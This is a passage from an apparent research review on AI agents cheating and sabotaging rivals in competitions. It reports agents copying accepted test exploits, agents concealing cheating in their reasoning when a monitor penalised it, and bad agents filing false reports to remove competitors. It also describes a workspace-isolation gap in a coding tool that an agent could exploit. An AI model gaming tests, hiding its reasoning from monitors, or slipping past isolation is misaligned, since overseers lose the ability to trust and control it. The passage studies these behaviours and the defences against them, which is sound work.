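When agents saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the shared record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that saw them in the record still cheated. Most of these experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

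The agents cheated an automatic test and didn't harm one another, so this is only indirect evidence about sabotage. But it suggests that publishing winning work is risky, because if an agent wins by disabling a rival, others may copy the method.

Sharing information also helped. When an honest agent warned the others in the team chat that the test was faulty, the number of agents that cheated fell from 54 to 18 out of 84. The warning was much less effective if the system had already accepted the cheat, and 82% still cheated in that case. Vaid recommends checking work against hidden tests before marking it as accepted.

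### Penalties and false reports

Subtracting a penalty from an agent's reward when the trainer detects sabotage will discourage that sabotage, but it may also teach the agent to hide other sabotage. Vaid describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which agents lost reward when a monitor found signs of cheating in their written reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the agents kept cheating and wrote reasoning that concealed it.

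An organiser who doesn't train the agents can remove offenders from the contest. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested ways to do this when agents report each other. Their agents advertised products on social media, competed as chatbots for users, or fished in a shared lake. Half were good and half were bad. The researchers made some of the bad agents by training a model on poor advice or insecure computer code, neither of which was related to these tasks.

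The bad agents broke the rules more often, and in the social media and chatbot settings they also filed false reports to eliminate competitors. When every report led to removal, these two settings lost good agents almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishing setting, the same bad agents mostly filed accurate reports, probably because overfishing by others reduced their catch.

Ye and Steinhardt's best rule gives each agent a reputation:

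(2 + v) / (3 + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f)),

where v is the number of its reports that a checker has confirmed, f is the number the checker has rejected, and k sets how severely false reports count. Every new report adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the accused. The checker, a small language model, examines the accused only when this score reaches ⅔, which is the reputation of a newcomer.

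The sum in the formula makes the penalty for each false report larger than the one before. Without it, an agent could protect its reputation by mixing true reports with false ones. The table shows what would happen to such an agent if k were 3.

| Reports filed | True and false reports count equally | False reports count three times as much | The penalty also escalates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
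| 1 true and 1 false | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 10 true and 10 false | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| 100 true and 100 false | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

After ten true and ten false reports, a further report counts only about a tenth as much as a newcomer's under the escalating rule.

The next table compares five rules for removing bad agents when those agents came from training on unrelated data. A score of 1 means the rule is no better than chance at removing bad agents rather than good ones, and higher scores are better.

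| Response to a report | Social media | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the accused | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Remove the accused if the checker agrees | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Also remove the reporter if the checker disagrees | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Use reputations, counting true and false reports equally | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Use reputations with escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

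Removing false reporters backfired among the chatbots because both the good agents and the checker sometimes make mistakes. But it was the best rule in all three settings when the researchers told the bad agents to abuse the reporting system. Escalating penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent.

These results show that an organiser can remove bad agents more accurately, but not that the threat of removal made any agent behave better. The method also depends on agents keeping the same identity. A company whose agent has lost its reputation could enter a new copy, which would start again at 0.67 unless the organiser tracked companies instead of individual agents.

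### Separate workspaces

AI agents are much easier to separate than human colleagues. An organiser can give each agent its own copy of the files and block any command that would change another copy. The organiser can also let agents read files they cannot change. In *MechMath Agent Team* (2026), a system for mathematical research, agents can read the earlier work they need but can write only in their own folders.

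Telling agents to stay out of each other's way is less reliable than giving them separate workspaces. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) compared both approaches on two sets of programming tasks, PaperBench and Commit0-Lite.

| Arrangement | PaperBench score | Commit0-Lite score |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 57.2 | 53.1 |
| Several agents sharing a workspace, with instructions not to interfere | 55.5 | 56.1 |
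| Several agents in separate workspaces | 63.3 | 59.1 |

These agents were cooperating, so the separate workspaces prevented accidents rather than sabotage. Rivals with a reason to interfere would probably follow instructions even less.

The barriers also have gaps. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that Anthropic's programming tool stops an agent in a separate workspace from editing the main copy of a project. If the agent uses the command language Bash, the tool also blocks commands that try to redirect changes to the main copy. If it uses PowerShell, another common command language, the tool checks only which folder the command starts in. An agent determined to reach a rival's work might exploit a difference like this.

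Separate workspaces would have blocked much of the sabotage in Anthropic's experiment with three agents rewriting one program, because the agents could not have shut down each other's programs. Somebody would still have had to choose which version to keep. Separate workspaces also do not help when agents compete for the same customers or a shared budget.

Complete isolation would also prevent useful cooperation. Isolated agents could not warn each other about a faulty test, as agents did in Vaid's experiments, or agree to a truce after discovering that their instructions conflict. In the sepsis task, Srinivasan and colleagues improved safety by letting one agent change everyone's code, which complete isolation would forbid. A compromise is to let agents exchange messages and read approved work, but let only one trusted agent change the others' work.

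A rival with no access to an agent's files could still mislead the agent through responses it reads. Guerra and colleagues had agents answer questions after seeing six other responses. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, the agents' average support for a particular false claim rose from 14% to 33% when all six responses made that claim.

### A score that no contestant can change

For AI agents, an outside candidate that the others cannot sabotage could be an older model working in a separate environment, or a score that the organiser sets before the contest.

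The effect depends on how the organiser uses that score. Suppose two agents would score 85 and 82 on a test, the fixed score is 80, and the weaker agent can take 5 points from the stronger.

| Rule | Does sabotage help the weaker agent? |
|---|---|
| The highest score wins | Yes, it wins by 82 to 80 |
| The highest score wins, if it is above 80 | Yes, it still wins |
| Every agent that scores above 80 wins | No, it already has a prize |

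Under the middle rule, the fixed score acts like an outside candidate. If the agents were unsure of reaching 80, the fixed score would give them more reason to improve their own work, but they would still gain by weakening each other. The last rule rewards absolute performance, so it removes that gain as long as the fixed score does not rise with the contestants' average.

Giving judges a fixed correct answer can also make them more reliable. In the study by Guerra and colleagues, judges without one gave correct answers an average of 3.91 out of 5 and wrong answers 2.32. With the correct answer, they gave 4.90 and 1.60, which roughly doubled the gap from 1.59 to 3.30 points. The gap would probably be smaller in practice, because the correct answers they rated came from the same answer key they were given, so they only had to spot a match.

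Many open-ended tasks have no correct answer, and a fixed score can become too easy to reach as models improve. Agents may also cheat a fixed standard even when they have no reason to harm each other. In Vaid's experiments, no rival could alter the faulty test, but many agents still wrote code to exploit it. Hidden tests make this harder, because an agent cannot write code to fit answers it has not seen.
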